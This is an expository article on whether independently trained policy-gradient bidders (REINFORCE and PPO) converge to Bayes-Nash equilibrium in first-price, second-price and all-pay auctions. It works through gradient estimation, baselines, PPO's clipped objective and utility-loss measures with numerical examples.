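# Do Independent Policy-Gradient Learners Reach Equilibrium in Auctions?

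## Auctions, equilibrium bids and independent learners

An auction sells an object to the highest bidder, under rules that fix in advance who pays what. The best bid depends on what the other bidders do, so economists study auctions as games. For some auctions they can calculate an equilibrium, which is a set of bidding strategies that no bidder would gain by abandoning alone. In recent years researchers have also simulated auctions in which each bidder uses a neural network to turn its value for the object into a bid. They train the networks by policy gradient, a method that changes a strategy's parameters in the direction estimated to raise its expected payoff. Each bidder only adjusts its bids in response to the payoffs it receives over many auctions, without calculating an equilibrium. The bids still often settle close to equilibrium, and it is not obvious why.

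### Formats, values and bid functions

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its own bid, so the format is commonly used to model contests such as lobbying or research races, where losers don't recover what they spent. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, companies and governments use first-price auctions to procure goods, award public contracts and allocate mining leases, while search engines use second-price auctions to sell advertising space.

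Each bidder has a value for the object, which is the most it would be willing to pay. In the private-values model, a bidder knows its own value but not the others'. It also knows the prior, the probability distribution from which the values are drawn. The simplest version also assumes that the values are independent (one bidder's value carries no information about another's), that all bidders have the same prior, and that they care only about expected profit. In many real sales, the values are not independent. For example, companies bidding for an oil lease each have a private estimate, or signal, of how much oil there is, and each would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's.

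A bidder therefore needs a bid function, a rule that gives a bid for every value it might have. A bidder's best response is the bid function that maximises its expected payoff given its rivals' bid functions. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of bid functions, one per bidder, in which each is a best response to the rest. Vickrey brought the idea into auction theory in 1961, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, by applying John Nash's equilibrium concept to functions from values to bids. Vickrey also suggested that a bidder might learn its rivals' functions by study or by watching enough plays. The bidder then treats the rivals' bids as "fixed, at least for the time being" and looks for an improvement, which it cannot find in equilibrium.

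### Two bidders with uniform values

One small first-price auction serves as the running example. There are two bidders, and each has a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the rival always bids half its value. A bid of b then beats the rival whenever the rival's value is below 2b, and with uniform values that happens with probability 2b (for b up to 0.5, above which the bid wins for certain). A bidder with value v who bids b earns v − b on winning and nothing on losing, so its expected payoff is

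(v − b) · 2b = 2vb − 2b².

The derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. A bidder's best response to a rival who bids half its value is therefore to bid half its own value. The same holds for the rival, so both bidding half their values is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

A bidder with value 0.8 therefore bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 0.32. If it bid 0.3, it would keep more when it won but win less often, and its expected payoff would be 0.30. If it bid 0.5, it would always win but keep less, and its payoff would again be 0.30. Bidding the full 0.8 would give it a payoff of zero.

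Bidders bid closer to their values when they have more rivals. Vickrey showed that, in equilibrium, N bidders with uniform values each bid (N − 1)/N of their value, so with ten bidders, someone with a value of 0.8 bids 0.72. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) restates the general rule that symmetric bidders with independent private values each bid the expected highest value among the others, given that it lies below their own.

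The second-price and all-pay auctions also have equilibria in the same two-bidder setting. In the second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding its value, whatever the rival bids, because a lower bid can only lose profitable wins and a higher bid can only add wins at a loss. In the all-pay auction, suppose the rival bids half the square of its value. A bid of b then wins with probability √(2b), so the expected payoff is v√(2b) − b, which is highest at b = v²/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half the square of their values.

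| Format | Who pays | Equilibrium bid at value v | Bid at value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | the winner, its own bid | v/2 | 0.40 |
| Second-price | the winner, the other bid | v | 0.80 |
| All-pay | both bidders, their own bids | v²/2 | 0.32 |

In all three auctions, the bidder with value 0.8 wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 0.32, and the seller's expected revenue is 1/3. This is an example of the revenue-equivalence theorem, which Vickrey proved for uniform values and a wider class of distributions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Roger Myerson extended it in 1981 to any efficient auction with symmetric, risk-neutral bidders in which a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing.

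A trained network will rarely match such a function exactly, so the literature uses a looser notion. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no bidder can gain more than ε by changing its own bid function alone. Suppose both bidders in the first-price example bid 60% of their value. The best response is still to bid half, because the chance of winning is still proportional to the bid. Switching to it raises the payoff of a bidder with value v by v²/60. Averaged over all values, the gain is 1/180, or about 0.0056, against an expected payoff of 0.133. A bidder whose value is 1 would gain about 0.017.

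Which of those two numbers is ε depends on the definition. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) defines ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium at the interim stage, when each bidder knows the prior and its own value. This definition limits the gain from deviating at every value, so the 60% bidders have ε = 0.017. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) uses the ex ante stage, when bidders know only the prior, and by that definition ε = 0.0056.

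### Why economists know so few equilibria

The running example is easy to solve because the bidders are alike, so guessing one common bid function is enough. When the bidders differ, each one's function depends on the other's, and Vickrey judged the mathematics of a complete treatment intractable. He showed that an equilibrium exists and worked out one special case, in which the first bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the second's is a fixed number that everyone knows. The second bidder has to randomise, because the first could always just outbid a predictable offer. With the fixed value at 0.8, the second bidder spreads its bids between 0.4 and 0.64.

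The natural next problem has two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed on different intervals. Its general form stayed open for half a century, until Kaplan and Zamir (2012) solved it in *Asymmetric first-price auctions with uniform distributions*. Even that solution covers only one object, two bidders and the simplest kind of prior.

Pieroth and colleagues write that economists typically have no explicit equilibrium bid function for auctions of several objects, for correlated values or for bidders who dislike risk. The conditions for equilibrium form a system of non-linear differential equations with no general solution theory, and the standard numerical techniques for solving such systems are unstable. Pieroth and colleagues also cite a proof by Cai and Papadimitriou that even approximating an equilibrium is NP-hard in simultaneous second-price auctions when bidders care about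 combinations of objects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) likewise reports that closed-form bids exist only for narrow families of auctions and that numerical methods scale poorly in the number of bidders and items.

Learning avoids the need to solve the equations. The researcher writes a program that draws values from the prior, gets a bid from each bidder's network, applies the auction rules and returns the payoffs. The networks then adjust in response to those payoffs. Changing the prior or the payment rule means changing a few lines of the simulator, whereas an analytical solution might take months or years. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes this approach for the multi-item and dynamic auctions in which the traditional methods become intractable. The procedure doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, so the researcher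 has to check the result afterwards.

A second motive, less to do with computation, is forecasting. Firms increasingly let software set their bids and prices, and economists would like to know what bids and prices will result. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, study price competition between firms partly for this reason and describe deep reinforcement learning algorithms as prime candidates for pricing agents in the field. A researcher who wants a solver can use whichever training procedure works best, but one who wants a forecast has to train the bidders roughly as real firms would, each with its own algorithm and its own data.

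### Three ways to set up the learners

Papers in this area use the terms "self-play" and "independent learning" for arrangements that differ in ways that matter for the outcome.

In a symmetric auction, every bidder needs the same bid function, so a single network can bid for each of them in turn and learn from all their payoffs. This is called symmetric self-play. Sharing a network leaves fewer parameters to learn and provides more experience from the same number of simulated rounds. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) uses this method for several policies that have symmetric objectives and bid against one another. The policies share one network, which PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm) updates from every policy's objective at once.

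Bidders that share a network are still rivals, so the update must be based on how one bidder's payoff would change if that bidder alone bid differently. An update that moved both bidders together to raise their common payoff would push bids in the running example below the equilibrium and towards zero, because each bidder expects (1 − k)/3 when both bid a fraction k of their values. That payoff is 1/6 at the equilibrium and rises towards 1/3 as k falls to zero. Sharing also means that, unless the network receives some input that tells the bidders apart, they all have the same bid function and cannot reach any equilibrium in which similar bidders behave differently.

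In the second arrangement, each bidder has its own network, updates it from its own payoffs, and treats the other bidders as part of the environment. These are independent learners in the strict sense. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) uses this arrangement in a simulated power market, where each agent has its own policy and value networks, updated separately with PPO. Separate learners can learn different strategies even when the game treats them identically, so they may reach an asymmetric equilibrium or no equilibrium at all.

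In both arrangements, as auction researchers normally use them, the simulator draws new values for every auction and the bidders carry no memory from one auction to the next. Past auctions affect a bidder only by slowly changing its network's parameters. It cannot retaliate against a particular rival for bidding aggressively last time, because it cannot see that the rival did so. This is also true of auctions with several stages. A bidder may see the first-stage price before it bids in the second stage, but the game starts over once the last object is sold.

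In the third arrangement, which drops that restriction, the same bidders meet repeatedly and their strategies may depend on what happened before. Rawat describes such a model, by Asker and colleagues (2020), in which two timber firms bid in a repeated first-price auction. Each firm bases its bids on its own stock of timber, its beliefs about the other's stock and the public history.

Memory changes the game because it makes threats possible. If both bidders in the running example bid next to nothing, a bidder with value 0.8 wins with probability 0.8 and expects about 0.64, twice its equilibrium payoff. In a single auction, that bidder could do better by bidding slightly more, which would win for certain and earn nearly 0.8. In a repeated auction, the threat of aggressive bidding in later rounds can outweigh this one-time gain of 0.16. Low bids may therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated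 game even though they are far from any equilibrium of the single auction. Calvano and colleagues (2020), whose result Rawat also reports, found similar behavior in price competition, where independent learners sustained prices above the competitive level and punished deviators. Those learners used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a strategy directly.

The term "self-play" does not distinguish among the three. Pieroth and colleagues use it throughout, although they train one network per player in some games and share weights in symmetric ones. *Algorithmic Predation* also uses it for firms that each have their own pricing policy. A report that "self-play converged" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many networks there were and what the bidders could remember.

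### A target that moves

Reinforcement learning was first developed for a single learner in an environment whose rules do not change. In *Independent learning in stochastic games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang call the classical framework inappropriate for several learners because it assumes a stationary environment and ignores the fact that other agents adapt. Pieroth and colleagues make the same point about the policy-gradient algorithms they use, whose convergence results assume a stationary environment that a game among learners does not provide.

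In the running example, a bidder's best bid changes as its rival learns. Early in training, the rival might bid only 30% of its value. A bidder with value 0.8 then does best to bid 0.3, which wins every time and earns 0.5. Later the rival learns to bid half its value. A bid of 0.3 now wins with probability 0.6 and earns 0.30 on average, and the best bid has risen to 0.4, although neither the auction rules nor the bidder's own behaviour has changed. The bidder's estimate of what a bid of 0.3 earns was correct when learned but is now wrong, and as the bidder adjusts, it makes the rival's estimates wrong too. Second-price auctions reduce this problem because bidding one's value is optimal against any rival. However, if the rival always bids 1, a bidder with a lower value receives no payoff from which to learn this.

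This mutual adjustment need not settle. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023) notes that learning algorithms can cycle, diverge or behave chaotically even in zero-sum games, where equilibria are comparatively easy to compute, and describes their convergence in auctions with continuous values and bids as largely unexplored. Three years later, Bürgermeister and colleagues still call it somewhat surprising that gradient learners end up close to Bayes-Nash equilibrium in economically relevant games. They say that a full theory of why this happens in the first-price auction, whose equilibrium has been known since 1961, remains an open task.

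## How REINFORCE and PPO adjust a bid function

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, uses a batch of simulated auctions to estimate how a small change in a bidder's network would affect its expected payoff. PPO adds techniques that stabilise the method and make more use of each batch. Both need the bids to be partly random, because the more obvious method, differentiating the auction's payoffs directly, gives the wrong gradient.

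### One training step

The network takes the bidder's value as input and returns two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The simulator draws the bid from the Gaussian (normal) distribution with that mean and spread. The mean, traced over all values, acts as the bid function, and σ measures how far individual bids scatter around it. In their sequential auctions, Pieroth and colleagues start the logarithm of σ at −3, which makes σ about 0.05 on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. A training step then has three parts:

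1. The simulator runs many thousands of auctions, drawing every bid from the Gaussian that the bidder's network gives for its value.
2. Each bidder uses its own values, bids and payoffs to estimate the gradient of its expected payoff with respect to its network's parameters θ.
3. Each bidder moves its parameters a small distance along that estimate, θ ← θ + η · gradient, where η is the learning rate.

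All bidders update from the same batch, so each estimate refers to the rivals as they were before the step.

The networks are small and the batches large. Pieroth and colleagues use two hidden layers of 64 nodes and simulate 20,000 games in parallel on a single graphics card. Kohring and colleagues use two hidden layers of only ten nodes but 262,144 auctions per step, so a run of 2,000 steps takes about half a billion auctions. They first use 50 steps of supervised training to teach the network to bid its full value. This prevents degenerate starting points, such as a network that bids zero, hardly ever wins and so has little to learn from.

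### The jump at the winning threshold

Estimating the gradient is the difficult part. Since the simulator is a computer program, it seems natural to differentiate each auction's payoff with respect to the bid and average the results. In the running example, a bidder with value 0.8 bids b = 0.3 against a rival who bids half its value. The bidder's payoff is 0.8 − b after a win and zero after a loss. The slope is −1 after a win, because any increase in the bid raises the price paid by the same amount, and 0 after a loss. The bid wins 60% of the time, so the average slope is −0.6.

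The expected payoff from a bid b is 1.6b − 2b², and its slope at b = 0.3 is 1.6 − 4(0.3) = +0.4. Raising the bid slightly would therefore increase the expected payoff, but the averaged slopes push the bid down.

Suppose the bidder raises its bid from 0.3 to 0.31. It pays 0.01 more in the 60% of auctions it was already winning, which costs 0.006 on average. It also wins a further 2% of auctions, each worth about 0.5, which brings in 0.010. The net gain is 0.004, or 0.4 per unit of bid. The slopes of realised payoffs include only the cost. They miss the gain because it comes from turning losses into wins, and an infinitesimal raise does that only when the rival bids exactly 0.3, which almost never happens. A larger batch doesn't help, because the slope in each auction still leaves out the gain.

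Kohring and colleagues state formally that the derivative of the expected payoff does not equal the expected derivative of the payoff. Swapping the derivative and the expectation requires, among other things, a payoff that is continuous in the bid, but an auction's payoff jumps at the bid where losing becomes winning.

The error also persists as training continues. Against the half-bidding rival, the average realised slope is −2b for any bid b up to 0.5, so it stays negative until the bid reaches zero. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) reports that back-propagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients through a network, steadily lowers the bids until all players bid zero at every value. The method also fails in other auction formats. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, so the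 realised slope is zero whether the bidder wins or loses, and the bidder never changes its bids. In an all-pay auction, the slope is always −1.

REINFORCE gets round the problem by randomising the bid. Heidekrüger and colleagues instead perturb the network's parameters and compare the resulting payoffs (a method called evolution strategies), while Kohring and colleagues smooth the auction itself so that the payoff no longer jumps.

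### Deriving the REINFORCE estimator

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE to reinforcement learning in 1992. Statisticians call the underlying method the score-function estimator. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trace it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on stable nuclear reactor design.

Fix the bidder's value, and let p(a) be the probability density with which its network bids a. Let u(a) be the payoff from bidding a, averaged over the rivals' bids. The expected payoff is the integral of p(a)u(a) over all bids, and its gradient with respect to θ is

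∇ ∫ p(a) u(a) da = ∫ u(a) ∇p(a) da = ∫ p(a) u(a) [∇p(a) / p(a)] da = E[ u(a) ∇log p(a) ].

The first equality moves the gradient inside the integral, where it applies only to the density because the parameters influence the payoff only by changing which bids are likely. The next equality multiplies and divides by p(a), and the last uses the identity ∇log p(a) = ∇p(a)/p(a). The score, ∇log p(a), gives the direction in which to move the parameters to increase the likelihood of bid a.

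The bidder estimates the gradient by multiplying each auction's realised payoff by the score of the bid it made, then averaging over the batch. The jump in the payoff no longer matters, because the method differentiates the density of the bidder's own bids, which is smooth, rather than the payoff. The estimator therefore needs only the final payoff of each auction, so it works with any simulator, as Mohamed and colleagues point out. It also works when bidders must choose from a grid of discrete bids, because it applies to both discrete and continuous variables, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) restates.

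The derivation requires the density to be smooth in the parameters and the range of possible bids not to depend on them. Mohamed and colleagues give a counterexample that is easy to adapt to bidding. Suppose a bidder drew its bid uniformly between 0 and a learned upper limit θ. Its average bid would be θ/2, which rises by 1/2 for each unit of θ, but the estimator would return −1/2. A Gaussian avoids this problem because every bid has positive density whatever the mean and spread.

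For a Gaussian, the score with respect to the mean is

(a − μ) / σ².

Back-propagation then carries this through the network to its parameters. In the running example, suppose the bidder with value 0.8 has a mean bid of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A bid of 0.35, one standard deviation above the mean, has a score of +20, and a bid of 0.25, one standard deviation below, has a score of −20.

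| Bid | Outcome | Chance | Payoff | Payoff × score | With a baseline of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | win | 70% | 0.45 | +9 | +3 |
| 0.35 | loss | 30% | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.25 | win | 50% | 0.55 | −11 | −5 |
| 0.25 | loss | 50% | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Average | | | | +0.4 | +0.4 |

If the two bids are equally frequent, the average of payoff times score is 0.4, which equals the true slope. The higher bid earns less per win but wins more often. Comparing the two bids' payoffs captures the gain from the extra wins, which the realised slopes leave out. The full Gaussian gives the same answer as long as nearly all bids lie between 0 and 0.5, where the formula for the expected payoff holds.

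### Why the noise grows as bids settle

The table also shows the estimator's main weakness, which is noise. The true slope is 0.4, but single auctions give estimates of 9, −11 or 0, so only the average over many auctions is informative.

The gradient estimate gets noisier as σ shrinks. A typical bid lies about one σ from the mean, so its score is about 1/σ in size, while the size of the payoff that multiplies it hardly changes with σ. The standard deviation of a single estimate therefore grows roughly as 1/σ. For a bidder with value 0.8 at its equilibrium bid of 0.4, it is about 7 when σ is 0.05 and about 36 when σ is 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 at this value takes about 5,000 auctions with the wider spread and nearly 130,000 with the narrower one. This happens because REINFORCE learns by comparing bids, and as the bids move closer together, the difference in their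 expected payoffs shrinks but the randomness of winning or losing does not.

Successful learning increases this noise. With Gaussian bids, this bidder's expected payoff is 1.6μ − 2μ² − 2σ². The last term is the payoff lost by scattering bids around the best one, so the gradient also pushes σ towards zero. In a first-price auction with continuous values, the equilibrium bids are deterministic, so the noise rises as the bidders approach equilibrium. Kohring and colleagues measured this growth, and *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* lists "policy collapse as standard deviation declines" among the problems still to be solved. At σ = 0 the score is undefined, and a bidder that never varies its bid cannot compare the payoffs of different bids. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) therefore generally require that a policy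 never become deterministic.

### Baselines and normalised payoffs

The bidder can remove much of the noise by subtracting a number, called a baseline, from its payoff before multiplying by the score. Mohamed and colleagues show that this leaves the average estimate unchanged because the score averages to zero. The score's average is the integral of p(a)∇log p(a), which equals the integral of ∇p(a). This is the gradient of total probability, which is zero because total probability is always 1.

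The last column of the table uses a baseline of 0.30, the expected payoff from bidding 0.3. The average is still 0.4, but the largest single estimate falls from 11 to 6 in absolute value, and the variance falls by about 60%. At the equilibrium bid, a baseline equal to the expected payoff of 0.32 cuts the variance by about 80%. The learner now also learns from losses, because when a low bid loses, its payoff of zero is below the baseline and the update makes that bid less likely. Even with the best baseline, the noise still grows as 1/σ.

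The baseline may depend on the bidder's value but not on the bid it sampled. Conditioning on value matters a good deal in auctions because expected payoffs vary widely with value. In the running example, a bidder with value v has an expected equilibrium payoff of v²/2, which is 0.32 at v = 0.8 and 0.005 at v = 0.1. If every bidder used the overall average of 1/6 as its baseline, a bidder with value 0.1 would earn far less than the baseline in nearly every auction, and the variance of its gradient estimates would be about a hundred times higher than with no baseline.

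Researchers also often normalise payoffs or clip extreme ones because, as Mohamed and colleagues explain, highly variable payoffs can produce highly variable gradients. In an auction, dividing all of a bidder's payoffs by the same positive number changes the length of its step but not its best response. Clipping changes the game, so it can change the best response too. If the simulator cut off payoffs at 0.3, the bidder with value 0.8 would gain nothing from paying less than 0.5, and its best bid against the rival that bids half its value would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

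### PPO's clipped objective

REINFORCE uses a batch for one step and then discards it. Taking several steps on the same batch would reduce the simulation needed, but after the first step the bids in the batch come from a policy that the bidder no longer uses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that repeated steps on the ordinary policy-gradient objective often lead to destructively large changes to the policy. They designed PPO to allow repeated steps without such changes.

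PPO needs two quantities for each bid in the batch. The advantage A measures how much better the bid did than the bidder could have expected. In a single auction this is the realised payoff minus V(v), the prediction of a second network, the value network, which learns the average payoff at each value by minimising its squared prediction error. The value network thus supplies a separate baseline for every value. The second quantity is the probability ratio

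r = p_new(a) / p_old(a),

where p_old is the density of the policy that generated the batch and p_new is the density of the policy as it stands after the steps taken so far. It starts at 1 and rises as the bid becomes more likely. Weighting the advantages by r corrects for the mismatch between the old bids and the new policy, and at r = 1 the gradient of rA is the REINFORCE estimate with a baseline.

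On its own, the average of rA still rewards large changes, because pushing up the ratio of every successful bid keeps increasing it. PPO therefore maximises the average over the batch of

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A ),

where clip(·) replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ by the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest δ = 0.2. When a bid did well, its contribution stops rising once the bid has become 20% more likely. When a bid did badly, the contribution stops rising once the bid has become 20% less likely.

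The earlier bidder, with value 0.8, mean 0.3 and spread 0.05, bids 0.35, wins and earns 0.45. The value network predicted 0.30, so the advantage is +0.15. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the update acts directly on the mean, σ is fixed, the learning rate is 0.002, and this is the only bid in the batch.

| Step | Mean before | Ratio r | Clipped objective | Slope | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
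| 1 | 0.300 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 3.00 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 1.12 | 0.168 | 2.96 | 0.312 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 1.23 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.312 |

At the third step the ratio exceeds 1.2. The objective then stays constant at 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.18, so the bid no longer moves the mean. Without the clip, further steps would move the mean to 0.35 because of one lucky auction.

Because the formula takes a minimum, the clip is one-sided and removes only the reward for moving too far in a favourable direction. Suppose other bids in the batch had pushed the mean down to 0.28. The ratio for the bid of 0.35 would then be 0.62, well outside the range. Since the bid did well, the unclipped term, rA = 0.093, is smaller than the clipped term, 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The minimum is therefore the unclipped term, and the bid still pulls the mean back up.

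For a bid one standard deviation from the mean, a 20% change in probability corresponds to moving the mean by about 0.2σ. That is 0.01 when σ is 0.05 and 0.001 when σ is 0.005, so the limit tightens as the spread narrows and the estimates get noisier. A learning rate that is too high can still overshoot the limit, because the first step on each batch starts at r = 1, where the clip has no effect.

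Each PPO iteration collects a batch with the current policy, computes the advantages, and then passes over the batch several times in small random portions, called minibatches, taking a gradient step on each. The new policy replaces the old one and generates fresh data only after these passes. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that a program can compute the ratio from the stored probabilities of the old actions, so it doesn't have to keep a copy of the old network.

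When several bidders learn at once, PPO's probability ratio corrects for changes in the bidder's own policy, but no term in the objective corrects for changes in the rivals' networks, which produced the other bids in the batch. Clipping may still help indirectly, because a bidder whose policy changes less between batches also changes its rivals' learning problem less.

PPO usually also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. For a Gaussian, the entropy is log σ plus a constant, so the bonus counteracts the pressure on σ to shrink. In the running example, σ affects the objective through −2σ² + k log σ, where k is the weight on the bonus, and this is highest at σ² = k/4. A weight of 0.01 would hold σ at 0.05 and reduce the expected payoff by 0.005, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 0.32. A weight of 0.0001 would hold σ at 0.005, with almost no loss of payoff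 but estimates ten times as noisy. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* includes the bonus in its auction version of PPO, but its pseudocode gives the bonus a minus sign, which contradicts the accompanying text and would penalise randomness.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with δ = 0.2, 0.76 with δ = 0.1 and 0.70 with δ = 0.3. Without a clip or penalty it was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies gave 0.74 at best. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30, but over the last 100 episodes it led in only 19, while another algorithm, ACER, led in 28. These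 results are good evidence that clipping stabilises repeated updates, but every task had a single learner, so they don't show whether several PPO learners approach an equilibrium.

### Single bids and several stages

Much of PPO's design is meant for long sequences of actions, which reinforcement learning problems usually involve. A sealed-bid auction ends after one bid, so *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* treats each auction as a complete episode. The advantage is then just the payoff minus the baseline, because there are no later rewards to predict. If a bidder also took only one gradient step per batch, the probability ratio would be 1 whenever it computed a gradient, so the clip would never apply, and PPO without an entropy bonus would be REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

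In this setting, PPO can add a good baseline at every value, several steps per batch with a limit on how much the policy changes, and control over the spread of bids. Reusing data helps less here than in robotics because auctions can be simulated so quickly. In Kohring and colleagues' experiments, a REINFORCE step on 262,144 single-object auctions took about 0.009 seconds.

The value network is more useful when the auction has several stages. One of the games Pieroth and colleagues study is a sale of two identical objects, one after the other, to three bidders who each want only one. In the first-price version with uniform values, the equilibrium is to bid a third of one's value for the first object and half of it for the second. A bidder with value 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.469 from the whole sale. Suppose it loses the first object to a bid of 0.3, which reveals that the winner's value was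 0.9. The remaining rival's value is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.9, so the bidder wins the second object with probability 8/9 and now expects a payoff of 0.356.

To judge the first bid, REINFORCE multiplies its score by the payoff from the whole sale. With a baseline of 0.469 subtracted from that payoff, the first bid counts as −0.069 if the bidder goes on to win the second object and as −0.469 if it doesn't, although that outcome depends partly on luck unrelated to the first bid. Mohamed and colleagues identify such terms, which the parameter in question does not influence, as a source of pure noise. A value network can replace the second-stage outcome with a prediction, and the first bid then counts as 0.356 − 0.469 = −0.114 whether or not the bidder wins the second object.

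PPO commonly uses a formula that covers both treatments. For each stage t, it computes the prediction error

d(t) = payoff(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t),

where V(t) is the predicted payoff from stage t onwards and γ is a discount factor, equal to 1 if later payoffs count in full. The advantage at stage t is d(t) + γλ · d(t + 1) + (γλ)² · d(t + 2) and so on to the last stage. Setting λ = 1 recovers the realised total minus the baseline, λ = 0 relies entirely on the prediction for the next stage, and values in between mix the two.

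When an auction has several stages and λ is below 1, the value network's prediction replaces part of the payoff, so an error in the prediction shifts the average estimate. In a single-bid auction, an outdated value network only adds noise, because any baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged. Suppose the rivals have begun to bid more aggressively for the second object, so the bidder's true expected payoff after losing the first is 0.25, but its value network still predicts 0.356. The update then overestimates the payoff from losing the first object and pushes the first-stage bid too low until the value network learns the lower value.

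## How distance from equilibrium is measured

After training, researchers can measure how far the bidders' learned bid functions are from equilibrium by calculating how much more a bidder could earn by switching to a best response. They can also measure how far each learned function is from a known equilibrium function. Only the first method works when the equilibrium is unknown, but it requires finding a best response, which is hard in auctions with several stages.

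### Utility loss

A bidder's utility loss is the expected payoff it gives up by playing its strategy instead of a best response to its rivals. The interim loss at a given value is the highest expected payoff any bid could earn, minus the expected payoff from the bid its strategy prescribes at that value. The ex ante loss is the same difference for whole bid functions, calculated before the bidder learns its value. In a single-round auction, the best bid function consists of the best bid at every value, so the ex ante loss is the average of the interim losses over the prior.

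In the running example, a bid of b against a rival who bids half its value has an expected payoff of 2b(v − b). If the bidder bids s·v, where s is at most 1/2, its interim payoff is therefore 2s(1 − s)v². The average of v² is 1/3, which makes the ex ante payoff

2s(1 − s)/3.

This is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/6. The ex ante loss is therefore

1/6 − 2s(1 − s)/3 = (1 − 2s)²/6.

| Slope s | Expected payoff | Loss | Share of equilibrium payoff lost |
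|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.488 | 0.1666 | 0.0001 | 0.06% |
| 0.45 | 0.1650 | 0.0017 | 1% |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0067 | 4% |
| 0.30 | 0.1400 | 0.0267 | 16% |

A bidder with a slope of 0.4 bids 20% too little and loses only 4% of its payoff. In this auction, the share of payoff lost is the square of the proportional error in the bid, because the payoff curve is flat at its peak. Cutting the loss by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the bidding error only by a factor of 10. Even an absolute loss of 0.0001 allows a slope error of about 0.012, or 2.4% of the bid.

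An ex ante loss can also be small even when a bidder makes a large mistake at rare values. Suppose a bidder bids v/2 except when its value is above 0.99, where it bids zero. Its ex ante loss is about 0.005, less than that of the bidder with slope 0.4. At a value of 1, however, its interim loss is 0.5, which is all it could have expected to earn. Kohring and colleagues therefore estimate the worst interim loss by trying an evenly spaced grid of alternative bids at each sampled value and taking the largest gain over all values and bidders. A limit on the worst interim loss also limits the ex ante loss, but the reverse doesn't hold.

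### Learned rivals and equilibrium rivals

A bidder's loss depends on its rivals' strategies. The definition of approximate equilibrium uses the strategies the rivals actually play, which here are the learned ones. When an equilibrium is known, Pieroth and colleagues also measure each learned strategy's loss against rivals who play that equilibrium. This loss is much easier to calculate because the known equilibrium strategy is a best response, so they don't have to search for one.

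The two losses can differ. Suppose bidder A bids half its value and bidder B bids 40% of its value. Against a rival who plays the equilibrium, A loses nothing. B's bids never exceed 0.4, though, so A overpays whenever its value is above 0.8, and its loss against B averages 0.01. B's loss is 0.0067, since A really does play the equilibrium. (If both bidders use the same slope of at most 1/2, the two measures happen to agree, and the formula above gives both.)

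The difference can be much larger when a game has several equilibria. In the two-bidder second-price auction, suppose one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so both have zero loss against their actual rival. Against a rival who bids its value, however, each would earn nothing on average, compared with 1/6 from bidding truthfully. Measured this way, each bidder loses the entire payoff of the truthful equilibrium, even though the two bidders' actual strategies are also an exact equilibrium.

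Researchers combine the players' losses to describe a whole set of strategies with one number. NashConv is the sum of the losses, and exploitability is their average. For bidders A and B, NashConv is 0.0167 and exploitability is 0.0083. The ε in the definition of approximate equilibrium is the largest loss, 0.01, which is more than the exploitability. ε is never more than NashConv, but with n players it can be as much as n times the exploitability.

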